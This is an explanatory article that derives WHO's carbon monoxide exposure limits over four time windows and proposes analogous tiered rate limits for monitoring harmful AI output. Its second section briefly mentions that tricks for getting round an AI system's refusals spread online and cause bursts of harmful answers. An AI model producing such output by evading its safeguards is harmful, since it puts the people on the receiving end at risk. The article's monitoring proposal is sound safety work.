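# Carbon monoxide exposure limits as a model for graded thresholds on harmful AI output

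## What is a time-weighted exposure limit, and what would its AI counterpart be?

Carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas that people cannot see, smell or taste. It forms when wood, gas or any other carbon fuel burns without enough air. A faulty heater can fill a closed room with it in ten minutes. A stove with a cracked flue can leak a little all day, at a level that would look harmless in any single hour. Both can make people ill, and a single limit would deal badly with at least one of these cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes four limits, each an average over a different length of time, from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

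Companies that run AI systems have a roughly similar problem. A system that millions of people use will sometimes give an answer that helps someone do damage. Those answers may come gradually over a year, or many may come in one afternoon after a trick for getting round the system's refusals spreads online. The people who test and monitor AI systems could also set limits over several lengths of time, so that a burst triggers action while the total is still small. This is a proposal; no known AI safety framework copies the WHO scheme, and gas and text differ in enough ways that the comparison needs to be justified.

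### What the gas does in the body

Inhaled carbon monoxide passes through the lungs into the blood and attaches to haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. This forms carboxyhaemoglobin (COHb), which doctors report as a percentage of all haemoglobin. According to *WHO Guidelines for Indoor Air Quality* (WHO, 2010), the bond is about 245 times as strong as haemoglobin's bond with oxygen. Tissues get less oxygen because haemoglobin that holds carbon monoxide cannot carry oxygen, and the remaining haemoglobin releases its oxygen less easily.

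The concentration is the amount of gas in the air, in milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³) or parts per million (ppm; for carbon monoxide, 1 ppm is a little over 1 mg/m³). COHb measures the dose inside the body, and it lags behind the concentration. The UK government's toxicological overview, *Carbon monoxide* (2022), puts the ordinary COHb level in a non-smoker at 1 to 2%. In air with a steady 100 ppm, that person's COHb rises until it levels off at about 14%. At a steady 10 ppm, it levels off at 1.6%.

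The level in the blood takes hours to climb, so someone who leaves the room after ten minutes stays far below the final figure. The body also clears the gas slowly. In ordinary air, half of the carbon monoxide leaves the blood in 320 minutes, so after sixteen hours of clean air, or three halvings, about an eighth of the extra remains. The effect of a given concentration therefore depends on how long the exposure lasts and how much time the body has had to recover from the last one.

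### How an average loses a peak

The simplest way to combine concentration and time is to multiply them and sum over the whole period, which gives the cumulative exposure. Suppose the faulty heater holds a room at 300 mg/m³ for ten minutes, and then the room is cleared at once. (Real rooms fill and empty gradually, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) Ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so the cumulative exposure is 50 mg/m³-hours. A stove that leaks steadily at 2.1 mg/m³ for 24 hours also gives about 50. Anyone who looked only at the total would think the two cases equal.

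A time-weighted average is that total divided by the length of the period, so that each level counts for as long as it lasted. The period is called the averaging window. For an eight-hour shift the formula is:

E = (C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ + … + CₙTₙ) ÷ 8

Here each C is a concentration and each T is the number of hours it lasted. The US workplace rule on air contaminants, as hosted by the online law library Chan Robles, gives the example of a substance with an eight-hour limit of 100 ppm. An employee spends two hours at 150 ppm, two at 75 ppm and four at 50 ppm. The average is 81.25 ppm, so the exposure is acceptable, even though the employee spent a quarter of the shift at one and a half times the limit. Safety+Health's *Calculating PELs and maintaining compliance* explains that this type of permissible exposure limit (PEL) allows concentrations above the limit for limited periods as long as the average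 stays below it.

A longer averaging window hides more of a short peak. The heater's ten-minute peak averages 200 mg/m³ over a quarter of an hour, 50 over an hour, 6.3 over eight hours and 2.1 over a day. The same effect appears in UK homes, where monitoring summarised in *Carbon monoxide* found weekly averages of 0.3 to 2.7 mg/m³ in kitchens, but also 15-minute averages of around 180.

### The four limits

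A window limit is the highest average allowed over one stated averaging window. For carbon monoxide, WHO uses a set of four, with higher averages allowed over shorter windows. Such a set is called tiered limits. *WHO global air quality guidelines* (WHO, 2021) lists the current values. The third column of the table gives the sort of exposure WHO had in mind for each window. The last column gives the largest cumulative exposure allowed under each limit, which is the limit multiplied by the length of its window.

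| Averaging window | Window limit (mg/m³) | What it guards against | Most exposure it allows (mg/m³-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100 | Short peaks, such as those from an unvented stove | 25 |
| 1 hour | 35 | Longer episodes, such as those from a faulty appliance | 35 |
| 8 hours | 10 | Exposure over a work shift or much of a day | 80 |
| 24 hours | 4 | Long-term exposure | 96 |

The last column shows why WHO has four limits. With only the 24-hour limit, a household could be exposed to 384 mg/m³ for 15 minutes and still comply if it had no other exposure that day. That concentration is well within the 200 to 550 mg/m³ that experimenters measured in a tent with a kerosene stove, where the people exposed reached an average COHb of 21.5%. With only the 15-minute limit, a room could stay at 99 mg/m³ day and night and still comply, though on the UK figures the COHb of anyone living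 there would settle at around 12%.

Here are the heater and the stove against all four limits, with a second, leakier stove for comparison. "Over" marks an exceedance, a window whose measured average is above its limit.

| Exposure | Total (mg/m³-hours) | Worst 15 minutes | Worst hour | Worst 8 hours | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater, 300 mg/m³ for 10 minutes | 50 | 200 (over) | 50 (over) | 6.3 | 2.1 |
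| Stove, 2.1 mg/m³ all day | 50 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Leakier stove, 5 mg/m³ all day | 120 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 (over) |

The heater exceeds the short-window limits but not the 24-hour limit, while the leakier stove exceeds only the 24-hour limit. The smaller leak produces the same total exposure as the heater but stays within every limit.

The three shorter limits are meant to keep COHb from rising above 2%. WHO (2021) lowered the 24-hour limit to 4, from the 7 it recommended in 2010, and allows three or four days a year to exceed it. One bad day with the leakier stove would therefore not break the guideline, but the same leak every day would. The guidelines cover indoor and outdoor air, except in workplaces, and are not legally binding. Countries write their own standards, which WHO collects in its *Air Quality Standards database* (2026).

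Workplace rules can also set a ceiling, a value that must not be exceeded at any moment. In *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1972), the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) proposed an eight-hour average limit of 35 ppm for carbon monoxide and a ceiling of 200 ppm. The *Carbon monoxide* page of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, still listed that recommended ceiling in 2024, as 229 mg/m³. The heater would break the ceiling as soon as the level in the room passed 200 ppm, and no one would need to collect a quarter of an hour of readings first.

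In practice, the distinction between a ceiling and a short-window limit is not always clear. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Air contaminants* (2016), an employer who cannot monitor the air instantaneously checks a ceiling as a 15-minute average. A limit cannot be enforced over a shorter period than the instrument can measure, and this will apply to AI monitoring at least as much as to gas meters.

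### Capability, rate and harm

Much of the work on AI safety limits concerns what a model is able to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon. Testers score the model on tasks such as finding mistakes in a laboratory protocol or breaking into a practice computer network. They usually try hard to get the model's best performance because they want to learn what it could do for a determined user.

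A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

A harmful output is an answer, image or action from an AI system that falls in a defined category of harm. The harmful-output rate is the number of harmful outputs per unit of time. People often quote a share instead, such as one answer in 100,000, but a share doesn't reflect how much the system is used. Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. The rate is then 100 a day. If the number of users triples and the model's behavior doesn't change, the share stays the same but the rate rises to 300 a day.

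The heater arithmetic also applies to AI output. A hundred harmful outputs a day averages about four an hour. If 80 of them arrive between 2 and 3 p.m., the daily count is still 100, so anyone who checks only once a day sees nothing unusual. An hourly count would show a jump to about 20 times the usual level.

Harmful outputs also differ in how much harm they cause. One set of working instructions in the hands of someone with a laboratory and bad intentions could matter more than ten thousand crude insults that their readers shrug off. Estimating harm from a count of harmful outputs therefore requires knowing much more about who received them and what they did next.

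A model's capability corresponds to a source's potential to emit, a term from US air permits for the most a source could give off as designed. The rate of harmful output corresponds to the concentration of carbon monoxide in the air, and the resulting harm corresponds to the gas's effect on the body.

A source's potential to emit carbon monoxide can differ greatly from the concentration in the room. WHO notes in the indoor guidelines that a small stove burning low-grade solid fuel can emit enough carbon monoxide to kill unless a chimney takes the fumes outside for as long as the fire burns. Natural gas usually produces much less, but a gas appliance with poor maintenance or a blocked vent can also kill. A room with a dirtier fuel and a good chimney may therefore be safer than one with a cleaner fuel and a blocked vent. Likewise, a very capable model with good filters could produce fewer harmful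 outputs than a weaker model with none. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capability is an indirect proxy for risk, and warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release.

Concentration also doesn't reliably predict effect. In healthy people, the only ill effect researchers have reliably shown at COHb levels below 6% is a drop in the hardest exercise they can sustain. In people with heart disease, levels between 2 and 6% can make the condition worse. Even COHb, which is much more closely tied to the injury than the concentration in the air is, is a poor guide to how badly poisoned a particular patient is, according to *Carbon monoxide*. Regulators limit the concentration in the air anyway because they can measure it in time to act. The case for limiting an AI system's rate of harmful output would have to be the same, that the rate is a worse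 measure than harm itself but is available sooner.

Rate and concentration are the loosest match among these pairs, because the number of outputs per hour is more like the rate at which a stove emits carbon monoxide than the concentration in the room. WHO cites tests in which different kinds of incense emitted between 144 and 531 mg of carbon monoxide an hour. Whether that pushes a room over an eight-hour limit depends on the size of the room, the ventilation and how much incense people burn. An AI company can count the outputs that leave its servers, but the equivalent of the room is how far each output then spreads and among how many people, which the count doesn't include.

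## How did the WHO set the limits for 15 minutes, 1 hour and 8 hours?

WHO derived all three shorter limits from the 2% maximum for COHb. It calculated how much carbon monoxide in the air would bring an adult to that level in 15 minutes, in an hour and in eight hours.

This method works only because COHb is measurable and its effects are fairly well known. Concawe, an oil-industry body, notes that exposures come in many combinations of concentration and duration, and that a marker inside the body makes them simpler to handle. WHO had no such marker to use for carbon disulfide, a chemical used in making rayon. It started from the lowest concentration that seemed to harm factory workers, adjusted it for people outside the factory, and divided by ten for safety.

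### Which harm to prevent

Carbon monoxide has different effects at different COHb levels, so the limits depend heavily on which effect WHO wanted to prevent. The first three rows of the table below come from Health Canada's *Residential Indoor Air Quality Guideline* and the rest come from WHO.

| COHb | Effect |
|---|---|
| Above 2.4% | In people with coronary disease, the heart runs short of oxygen sooner during exercise |
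| Above 3.0% | In people with coronary disease, chest pain ends exercise sooner |
| 6% and above | In people with coronary disease, irregular heartbeats become more frequent and more complex |
| About 18 to 20% | Performance on behavioural tests falls by about a tenth (an estimate that draws partly on rats) |
| 25 to 30% | Headache and nausea; above this range people begin to lose consciousness |
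| 53 to 55% | Median level in people who die of uncomplicated poisoning |

WHO chose the effects at the top of the table. Coronary disease narrows the arteries that feed the heart muscle. When the heart works hard and those arteries can't deliver enough oxygen, the person feels chest pain, called angina. The same shortage shifts the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat's electrical trace recorded by an electrocardiogram. Carbon monoxide brings both on earlier because each litre of blood carries less oxygen and the narrowed arteries can't supply enough extra blood to compensate.

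The evidence comes from laboratory trials published between 1973 and 1998. Researchers gave carbon monoxide to patients with stable angina to raise their COHb, and compared their performance in exercise tests with and without the gas. The patients stopped exercising when angina began. For ethical reasons, the researchers raised COHb no higher than about 6%. Some of the trials were small, such as the one by Anderson and colleagues in 1973, which had ten patients.

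Without carbon monoxide, the patients lasted about 8.2 minutes on average. Allred and colleagues (1991), whose results WHO reports, found that a rise of 4.5 percentage points in COHb shortened that time by 36 seconds, or about 7%. The total energy patients could expend fell from about 64 kilocalories to about 30.

Healthy volunteers also reached exhaustion sooner in an exercise experiment by Ekblom and Huot (1972). They lasted about 5.2 minutes in clean air and about 30 seconds less with the same 4.5-point rise, and their energy expenditure fell from about 112 kilocalories to 90. WHO comments that the percentage loss is greater in the patients. That is true of energy, but the healthy volunteers lost more of their exercise time, about 10% compared with the patients' 7%. The energy figures deserve some caution, because it is hard to see how patients who stopped only 7% sooner could have expended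 less than half the energy.

The case for protecting heart patients therefore rests on why they stop exercising early, rather than on losing much more exercise time than anyone else. Healthy volunteers stop half a minute early because their leg muscles are short of oxygen, whereas patients stop because their hearts are. WHO considers it plausible that this extra strain on the heart could lead to heart failure, but says that no data exist to test the idea. It concedes that someone could argue the angina trials add little that a regulator needs, but replies that heart disease is a leading cause of sickness and death worldwide, so the people concerned are a large part of the population.

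The trials' results don't all agree. Health Canada's list of studies behind the 3.0% figure includes a 1987 paper by Sheps and colleagues whose title reports a "lack of effect" of low COHb levels in patients with heart disease.

The evidence on healthy people is weaker still. The only effect below 6% COHb that WHO accepts as reliable is that people can sustain maximal exercise for less time. Early experiments had reported poorer mental performance at COHb levels between 2.5 and about 10%, and WHO's guidelines of 2000 still cited impaired coordination and driving at 5.1 to 8.2%. By 2010, WHO had concluded that none of the early findings could be reproduced. In a double-blind study, where neither the volunteers nor the staff knew who was breathing the gas, no one reported symptoms below 20%. This is probably because blood flow to the brain increases as COHb rises, which keeps the brain's oxygen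 supply nearly constant up to about 20%.

US emergency exposure levels for airborne chemicals normally come in three grades, and the mildest marks the point where people start to feel discomfort. The National Research Council's *Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Selected Airborne Chemicals* (2010) omits the mildest grade for carbon monoxide, because susceptible people, such as heart patients, could already suffer a more serious effect at concentrations that the general population wouldn't notice.

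### Why 2%

In the trials that found an effect, average COHb was between 2.9 and 5.9% just after the patients breathed the gas and had fallen to between 2.0 and 5.2% by the end of the exercise test. The 2% criterion is at the bottom of the range in which researchers saw harm. WHO applied no safety factor to it, although it used a factor of ten for carbon disulfide. A large safety factor would have been impossible because a tenth of 2% is less than the body produces by itself.

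Health Canada reaches a similar limit by considering how much exposure raises COHb. It concludes that exposure should add no more than about 1.5 percentage points to a non-smoker's normal level of 0.5 to 1.0%, which gives a maximum of 2.0 to 2.5%, and it uses the lower figure. WHO used 2.5% in 2000, and a table in *Prevalence of hidden carbon monoxide poisoning in auto service workers* still gives that limit, citing WHO's European guidelines.

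The 2000 criterion was meant to protect non-smokers with coronary disease, including middle-aged and older people who don't know they have it. It was also meant to protect the fetuses of non-smoking pregnant women, since fetal COHb can settle 10 to 15% higher than the mother's. The criterion leaves out smokers because no limit on carbon monoxide in room air could bring their COHb down to 2%. Pan, Leonardi and Croxford (2020), in *Factors Contributing to CO Uptake and Elimination in the Body*, cite a London study in which smokers had COHb levels of about 5 to 8%.

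### From the blood back to the air

To turn 2% COHb into a concentration in air, WHO used the Coburn-Forster-Kane equation, which three physiologists published in 1965. It tracks the carbon monoxide entering the blood from the lungs, the small amount the body makes, and the amount breathed out again. In its linear form it is:

(A·Cₜ − B·V − P) ÷ (A·C₀ − B·V − P) = e^(−A·t ÷ (B·Q))

where A = K ÷ (M·H) and B = 1 ÷ D + L ÷ F.

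| Symbol | Meaning | Value used here |
|---|---|---|
| C₀, Cₜ | Carbon monoxide in the blood at the start and after t minutes, in mL per mL of blood | C₀ = 0.0016 (0.8% COHb) |
| P | Pressure of carbon monoxide in the inhaled air | Set by the limit being tested |
| V | Carbon monoxide that the body makes | 0.007 mL/min |
| M | Strength of haemoglobin's bond with carbon monoxide, relative to oxygen | 218 |
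| H | Oxygen held by haemoglobin | 0.2 mL per mL of blood |
| K | Pressure of oxygen in the lung's capillaries | 100 mmHg |
| D | Diffusing capacity: how readily the gas crosses from lung to blood | 28 mL/min per mmHg |
| L | Air pressure in the lungs, without water vapour | 713 mmHg |
| F | Fresh air reaching the lung's air sacs | 6,200 mL/min at rest; 17,000 in moderate exercise |
| Q | Blood volume | 5,460 mL |

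The starting level, the diffusing capacity (for men) and the blood volume (for someone weighing 70 kg) come from Pan and colleagues. The 0.2 follows from their figure for haemoglobin. The values of M, V and F come from experiments by Peterson and Stewart, as described in the National Research Council's *Previous Applications of the Coburn-Forster-Kane Equation to Predict Carboxyhemoglobin Levels*. The pressures K and L are standard textbook values. Using the WHO's value for M, about 245, would raise the eight-hour results below by only 0.10 to 0.15 points and barely change the others.

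In the equation, when the concentration of carbon monoxide in the air is steady, COHb moves towards its final level quickly at first and then more slowly, taking the same time to close each half of the remaining gap. With these values, that time is a little over four hours at rest and a little over two in moderate exercise. The resting figure is reasonable, since Pan and colleagues give a half-life of about four hours from the literature, though it is shorter than the UK overview's 320 minutes.

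The one-hour limit is 35 mg/m³, which is about 30.6 ppm, or a pressure of 0.0218 mmHg in the inhaled air. At that pressure, a resting adult's COHb would settle at about 5.0%, which is 4.2 points above its starting level of 0.8%. In one hour at rest, COHb rises by about 15% of that difference, or 0.6 points, to 1.4%. In one hour of moderate exercise, it rises by about 28% of the difference, to 1.9%.

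The linear form treats H as fixed, although carbon monoxide displaces oxygen as COHb rises. This hardly matters when COHb is near 2%, but at a constant 100 ppm the linear form gives a steady-state COHb of 15.8%, compared with about 14% in the UK overview.

### How well the equation predicts real blood

Coburn and his colleagues designed the equation to study the carbon monoxide that the body makes, so its accuracy for people breathing polluted air needed testing. Peterson and Stewart did much of this work. In 1970 they exposed volunteers to between 1 and 1,000 ppm, sometimes with a break in the middle, and found that the equation fitted the measured COHb better than the other formulas they tried. In 1975 they ran 50 more experiments on 22 men and women and found that it predicted COHb equally well whether people were sitting or exercising.

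Tikuisis and colleagues tested much sharper peaks in 1987. Eleven men breathed 1,500 ppm in five sessions of five minutes and, for the same cumulative exposure, 7,500 ppm in five sessions of one minute. The equation predicted 11.6% COHb for the longer sessions and 11.5% for the shorter ones, and the measured averages were 11.5% and 11.1%.

The equation is more reliable than some of the ways people have used it. In a second 1987 study, which imitated the air in an armoured vehicle during firing, its predictions were close when the researchers used their own values for breathing and affinity, but clearly too high when they used the values that NIOSH recommended. Smith, Steinberg and Gaydos (1996), in *Errors in derivations of the Coburn-Forster-Kane equation for predicting carboxyhemoglobin*, found mistakes in published versions of the equation. The US Army had used one faulty version until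 1985, and NIOSH was still using another.

### A resting adult or an active one?

Here are the results for all three limits. The last two columns give the concentration that would bring COHb to exactly 2% by the end of the window, calculated by working backwards, as WHO did.

| Window limit | COHb at the end, at rest | COHb at the end, moderate exercise | Air level that reaches 2%, at rest | Air level that reaches 2%, moderate exercise |
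|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg/m³ for 15 minutes | 1.3% | 1.8% | 220 mg/m³ | 118 mg/m³ |
| 35 mg/m³ for 1 hour | 1.4% | 1.9% | 62 mg/m³ | 37 mg/m³ |
| 10 mg/m³ for 8 hours | 1.4% | 1.4% | 16 mg/m³ | 15 mg/m³ |

WHO describes the calculation as being for a normal adult at rest, but the numbers don't fit that description well. A resting adult could breathe more than twice the 15-minute limit, and almost twice the one-hour limit, before reaching 2%. The values in the exercise column are much closer to the actual limits, which is consistent with the 2000 guidelines' description of a normal person doing light or moderate exercise. WHO wrote in 2010 that it did not recommend changing the existing limits, so the simplest explanation is that it kept the old values and described their basis loosely.

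The limits leave a margin for error of 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points of COHb for someone sitting still. For someone doing housework or climbing stairs, the two shorter limits leave only 0.1 or 0.2 points, and small changes in the assumptions would eliminate that margin. For example, the table keeps the diffusing capacity (D) at its resting value, although it rises with exertion. Raising D from 28 to 40 increases the one-hour result to about 2.1%.

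The starting level matters just as much. If the blood contains only the carbon monoxide the body makes, about 0.2% COHb according to the equation, the three results at rest fall to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2%. But the UK overview gives 1 to 2% as the ordinary range for non-smokers. An adult who starts at 1.5% reaches about 2.0% by the end of either the 15-minute or the 1-hour window at rest, and 2.4 or 2.5% in moderate exercise.

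Exercise makes almost no difference to the eight-hour result. Faster breathing brings carbon monoxide into the blood sooner, but it also clears it sooner, so the level at which COHb settles barely changes. After eight hours, COHb is most of the way to that level whether the person is resting or exercising. After 15 minutes it has hardly begun to rise, so the result depends on how fast the blood takes up carbon monoxide.

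WHO's choice of whom to protect affects the limits more than any of these details. If it had considered only healthy people and set the maximum carboxyhaemoglobin level at 6%, the same calculation for an active adult would allow roughly 140 mg/m³ for an hour, four times the present limit.

Even so, the calculation only partly protects heart patients. The 2% figure is based on them, but the calculation assumes the lungs and blood of a normal adult. COHb rises faster in people with anaemia because they have less haemoglobin. At high altitude, the blood carries less oxygen even before exposure to carbon monoxide. WHO thinks that even small increases in COHb could harm people with several heart and lung diseases at once, but says there are no data to check this.

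### Thirty or thirty-five?

The one-hour limit differs between WHO documents. WHO's 2010 guidelines attribute all three short limits, including 35 mg/m³ for one hour, to the European guidelines of 2000. But the *Summary of the guidelines* and the carbon monoxide chapter from that 2000 edition both give 30 mg/m³ for one hour. The 2000 edition also had a fourth limit of 60 mg/m³ for 30 minutes.

| | 2000 | 2010 |
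|---|---|---|
| Maximum COHb | 2.5% | 2% |
| Activity described | Light or moderate exercise | Rest |
| 15 minutes | 100 mg/m³ | 100 mg/m³ |
| 30 minutes | 60 mg/m³ | None |
| 1 hour | 30 mg/m³ | 35 mg/m³ |
| 8 hours | 10 mg/m³ | 10 mg/m³ |

The 35 mg/m³ limit was therefore not copied from the 2000 edition, and WHO's 2010 text gives no reason for the change. It could be a confusion of units, since 30 ppm is 35 mg/m³ at 20 °C, but that is a guess. A stricter criterion for the blood should have lowered the limit in the air if nothing else changed, but the limit rose.

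A European Commission project proposed a one-hour limit of 30 mg/m³ and Health Canada set one of 28.6 mg/m³, both near the old figure. Health Canada kept the same 2% maximum, assumed light exercise and used a newer model that it considers more cautious than the Coburn-Forster-Kane equation. WHO kept its limit of 35 mg/m³ in 2021, and the German Environment Agency's *Hygienic guide values for carbon monoxide* (2021) adopted it.

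Over a single hour, raising the limit from 30 to 35 mg/m³ makes little difference. During moderate exercise, COHb reaches 1.7% at the old limit and 1.9% at the new one. The change matters most to people who start with a higher COHb. An active adult who starts at 1.0% stays under 2% at the old limit but slightly exceeds 2% at the new one.

### Between the windows

The equation can produce a limit for any length of time, so the choice of 15 minutes, one hour and eight hours doesn't come from blood chemistry. WHO chose these times to match common kinds of exposure, from a short peak from a stove to a full work shift. Regulators also already used eight hours as an averaging period for outdoor air.

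An exposure that lasts between one and eight hours can meet every limit and still raise COHb too far. Suppose a faulty boiler keeps a room at 35 mg/m³ for two hours, and the air is clean for the rest of the day. The highest one-hour average is 35 mg/m³, the eight-hour average is 8.75 and the whole-day average is under 3, all within the limits. Yet an adult who is moderately active for those two hours reaches about 2.7% COHb, well above the level the limits are meant to prevent, and even an adult at rest reaches 2.0%.

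Under the 2000 edition, according to a footnote in WHO's summary, exposures at the 15-minute, 30-minute and one-hour limits should last no longer than the stated time and should not be repeated within eight hours. A second hour at 35 mg/m³ within that period would break this rule. The rule is needed because the one-hour limit protects people only if they have had time to clear the gas from their last exposure.

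The equation is of little use for setting limits beyond eight hours, because COHb levels off. At a steady 10 mg/m³ it settles at about 1.5 or 1.6%, and a resting adult could breathe about 13 mg/m³ indefinitely without exceeding 2% COHb. The 24-hour limit of 4 mg/m³ is far lower, so it must be based on something other than the 2% criterion.

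## Why does the 24-hour limit rest on different evidence?

WHO based the 24-hour limit on hospital records instead of blood chemistry. In many cities, more people go to hospital with heart attacks on days when the outdoor air contains more carbon monoxide, even at concentrations too low to raise a non-smoker's COHb to nearly 2%. WHO set the limit at 7 mg/m³ in 2010 and lowered it to 4 mg/m³ in 2021.

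According to the Coburn-Forster-Kane equation, a resting adult who breathes 4 mg/m³ indefinitely reaches a COHb of about 0.8%, which is normal for a non-smoker. At 7 mg/m³, COHb reaches about 1.2%. Both levels are well below 2%. Health Canada, by contrast, calculated its 24-hour limit from the 2% criterion.

### Harm at levels that barely change the blood

WHO's 2010 guidelines cite many population studies. Bell and colleagues (2009) found about 1% more hospital admissions for heart and circulatory disease in 126 urban US counties on days when the highest hourly carbon monoxide concentration was 1.2 mg/m³ higher. Another team found that heart attack admissions among elderly people in Australia and New Zealand rose by 2.9% for each extra 1 mg/m³. But two studies of long-term exposure at 1.2 to 1.8 mg/m³ found no significant link with heart disease.

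An extra 1 mg/m³ of carbon monoxide eventually raises COHb by only about 0.14 percentage points. In the angina trials, researchers saw an effect only after raising COHb by more than ten times that amount. WHO therefore considered whether carbon monoxide also does harm without depriving tissue of oxygen, through what it calls non-hypoxic mechanisms.

Carbon monoxide may cause harm by inflaming blood vessels. It makes platelets and the cells lining the vessels release nitric oxide, which turns into a more reactive chemical that damages the vessel wall. Platelets in a laboratory dish released nitric oxide at carbon monoxide concentrations as low as 12 mg/m³. Carbon monoxide may also cause harm through the immune system. Poisoning seems to alter a protein in the insulation around nerves, which the immune system then attacks. Poisoned rats became worse at learning mazes, but not if their immune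 systems already tolerated that protein.

These mechanisms might explain why some people develop brain damage days after a severe poisoning, but they explain extra heart attacks at 1 or 2 mg/m³ less convincingly. WHO acknowledges that no one had directly shown the effect on tissue in a living body or knew what dose would cause it. It also expects free carbon monoxide dissolved in the blood to be highest when exposure is high, which is the opposite of what would explain harm at low exposure.

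For long exposures, WHO suggests that cumulative exposure, which is concentration multiplied by time, is arguably a better measure than COHb. At a steady 5 mg/m³, a person's COHb is the same on the thirtieth day as on the second, but the cumulative exposure is 15 times as large. However, WHO did not limit exposure over a month or a year. A 24-hour average accounts for concentration and time within a single day, but not for exposure accumulated over previous days.

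The 2010 guidelines don't show how WHO arrived at 7 mg/m³. They say the limit should be lower than the eight-hour one because the exposure lasts three times as long, and suggest a value "possibly as low as 4.6–5.8 mg/m³", but the limit they then give is above that range. There is a possible explanation in *Ambient carbon monoxide and daily mortality* (Chen, Breitner and colleagues, 2021), which points out that an outdoor limit of 10 mg/m³ for the worst eight hours of a day is equivalent to about 7 mg/m³ for the whole day, since the other hours are usually cleaner. If WHO used that conversion, its first 24-hour limit was largely the eight-hour limit restated as a 24-hour average.

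### How many more heart attacks?

For the 2021 guidelines, WHO commissioned a review of the evidence on heart attacks. *Short-term exposure to carbon monoxide and myocardial infarction* (Lee, Spath and colleagues, 2020) combined 26 studies from 14 countries. Each study compared daily heart attack admissions or deaths with the average carbon monoxide level at the city's monitoring stations. Because each study compares a city with itself on different days, differences in diet or smoking between cities don't matter much, but weather, season and other pollutants still do.

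The combined relative risk was 1.052 per mg/m³, meaning 5.2% more heart attacks for each extra 1 mg/m³. It falls to 1.016 without three studies from one research group in East Asia, two of which covered much the same place and years. Those three found increases of 25%, 28% and 73% per mg/m³, while most of the others found less than 5%. The cities in the three studies had little carbon monoxide but a lot of nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, so other pollutants may have caused much of the apparent effect.

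WHO used a third figure, 1.019, which is the relative risk from studies with a median concentration above 1.15 mg/m³. WHO said it chose this figure because it excludes the obvious outliers, covers only hospital admissions, and comes from the range of concentrations where researchers had found an effect. The studies at lower concentrations gave a relative risk of 1.00, which means no effect.

The first reason is sound, but the third is weaker than it looks. With the outliers included, Lee and colleagues found a higher relative risk in the low-concentration studies (1.068) than in the high-concentration ones (1.044), though the low-concentration result was very uncertain. The "no effect" result also matches that of a single study, Wang and colleagues (2015), including its confidence interval of 0.998 to 1.003. That study is so much more precise than the others in its group that it probably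 determined the result almost entirely. Most of the other studies can't rule out an increase of 1.9%.

The limit depends heavily on which estimate is used. The table shows the results of applying WHO's method to each of the four estimates. The third column compares a day at 4 mg/m³ with a day at 1.15 mg/m³, and the last column gives the daily average at which the excess would reach the 5.4% that WHO calculated.

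| Studies included | Increase in heart attacks per mg/m³ | Excess on a 4 mg/m³ day | Daily average with a 5.4% excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 5.2% | 14.8% | 2.2 mg/m³ |
| Without the three outliers | 1.6% | 4.6% | 4.5 mg/m³ |
| Also without studies of deaths | 1.5% | 4.3% | 4.8 mg/m³ |
| Those above 1.15 mg/m³ (WHO's choice) | 1.9% | 5.4% | 4.0 mg/m³ |

Once the outliers are removed, the choice of studies has little effect on the result. Chance could change it more, because the 95% confidence interval around WHO's estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.7% per mg/m³, which would put the last column between 3.2 and 6.1 mg/m³.

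### From a risk to a limit

Setting a limit from a relative risk requires deciding how much extra risk is acceptable. For most pollutants, WHO starts with a limit on the annual average. It then sets the short-term limit at the 99th percentile of daily averages in a city that just meets the annual limit, the level that only one day in a hundred exceeds. Carbon monoxide has no annual limit, so WHO couldn't derive its 24-hour limit this way.

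It worked in the other direction:

- A day at 4 mg/m³ has (4 − 1.15) × 1.9% = 5.4% more heart attacks than a day at 1.15 mg/m³. At the old limit of 7 mg/m³, the excess is 11.1%.
- In a large international set of city measurements, the 99th percentile of daily averages is about three times the annual mean. A 99th percentile of 4 mg/m³ therefore implies an annual mean of about 1.33 mg/m³.
- That is close to 1.15 mg/m³, the level above which the studies showed a higher risk.
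- The worst permitted days would have (4 − 1.33) × 1.9% = 5.1% more heart attacks than an average day.

This calculation assumes the figure of 4 rather than deriving it. Multiplying 1.15 by three would give about 3.5 mg/m³. The calculation shows that 4 is a reasonable choice, but not that it is better than 3.5 or 4.5. China already had a 24-hour limit of 4 mg/m³, as Chen and colleagues mention, though WHO doesn't give this as a reason.

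The 3:1 ratio is also an average over very different places. In Chen and colleagues' data, the 99th percentile is 2.7 times the median in Taiwan, 4.5 times in the United States and 16 times in Romania. Ratios to the mean would be lower, because a few very bad days raise the mean above the median, but the spread of daily levels clearly varies a lot between countries.

WHO accepts an excess of about 5% because it should occur on only a few days. It allows three or four exceedances a year because one per cent of a year is 3.65 days. In a city with 2,000 heart attacks a year, or between five and six a day, four days with a 5% excess add about one heart attack a year.

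The old limit of 7 mg/m³ became an interim target for places that can't reach 4 mg/m³ soon. WHO estimates that for every 100 heart attacks on a day at 4 mg/m³, there are 106 on a day at 7 mg/m³. *Ambient carbon monoxide and cardiovascular-related hospital admissions*, a study of the Iranian city of Isfahan, reports a mean of 4.5 mg/m³ between 2010 and 2012. That average is above the current limit, which may be exceeded on only a few days a year.

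### Is carbon monoxide the cause?

Traffic produces carbon monoxide along with nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and all three tend to rise on the same days. Few of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed tried to separate their effects. Nine of the 26 had a high risk of bias because they didn't adjust properly for other influences, and none reported that the health risk rose steadily with the dose.

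Chen and colleagues did try to separate the pollutants' effects, in a study of about 40 million deaths in 337 cities. Deaths rose by 0.91% for each extra 1 mg/m³ of carbon monoxide on the previous day. They found no threshold below which the association disappeared, and the increase was steepest below 1 mg/m³. But in the 290 cities with data on both carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, adjusting for nitrogen dioxide changed the estimate from a 0.83% increase to a 0.20% decrease, and that decrease was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

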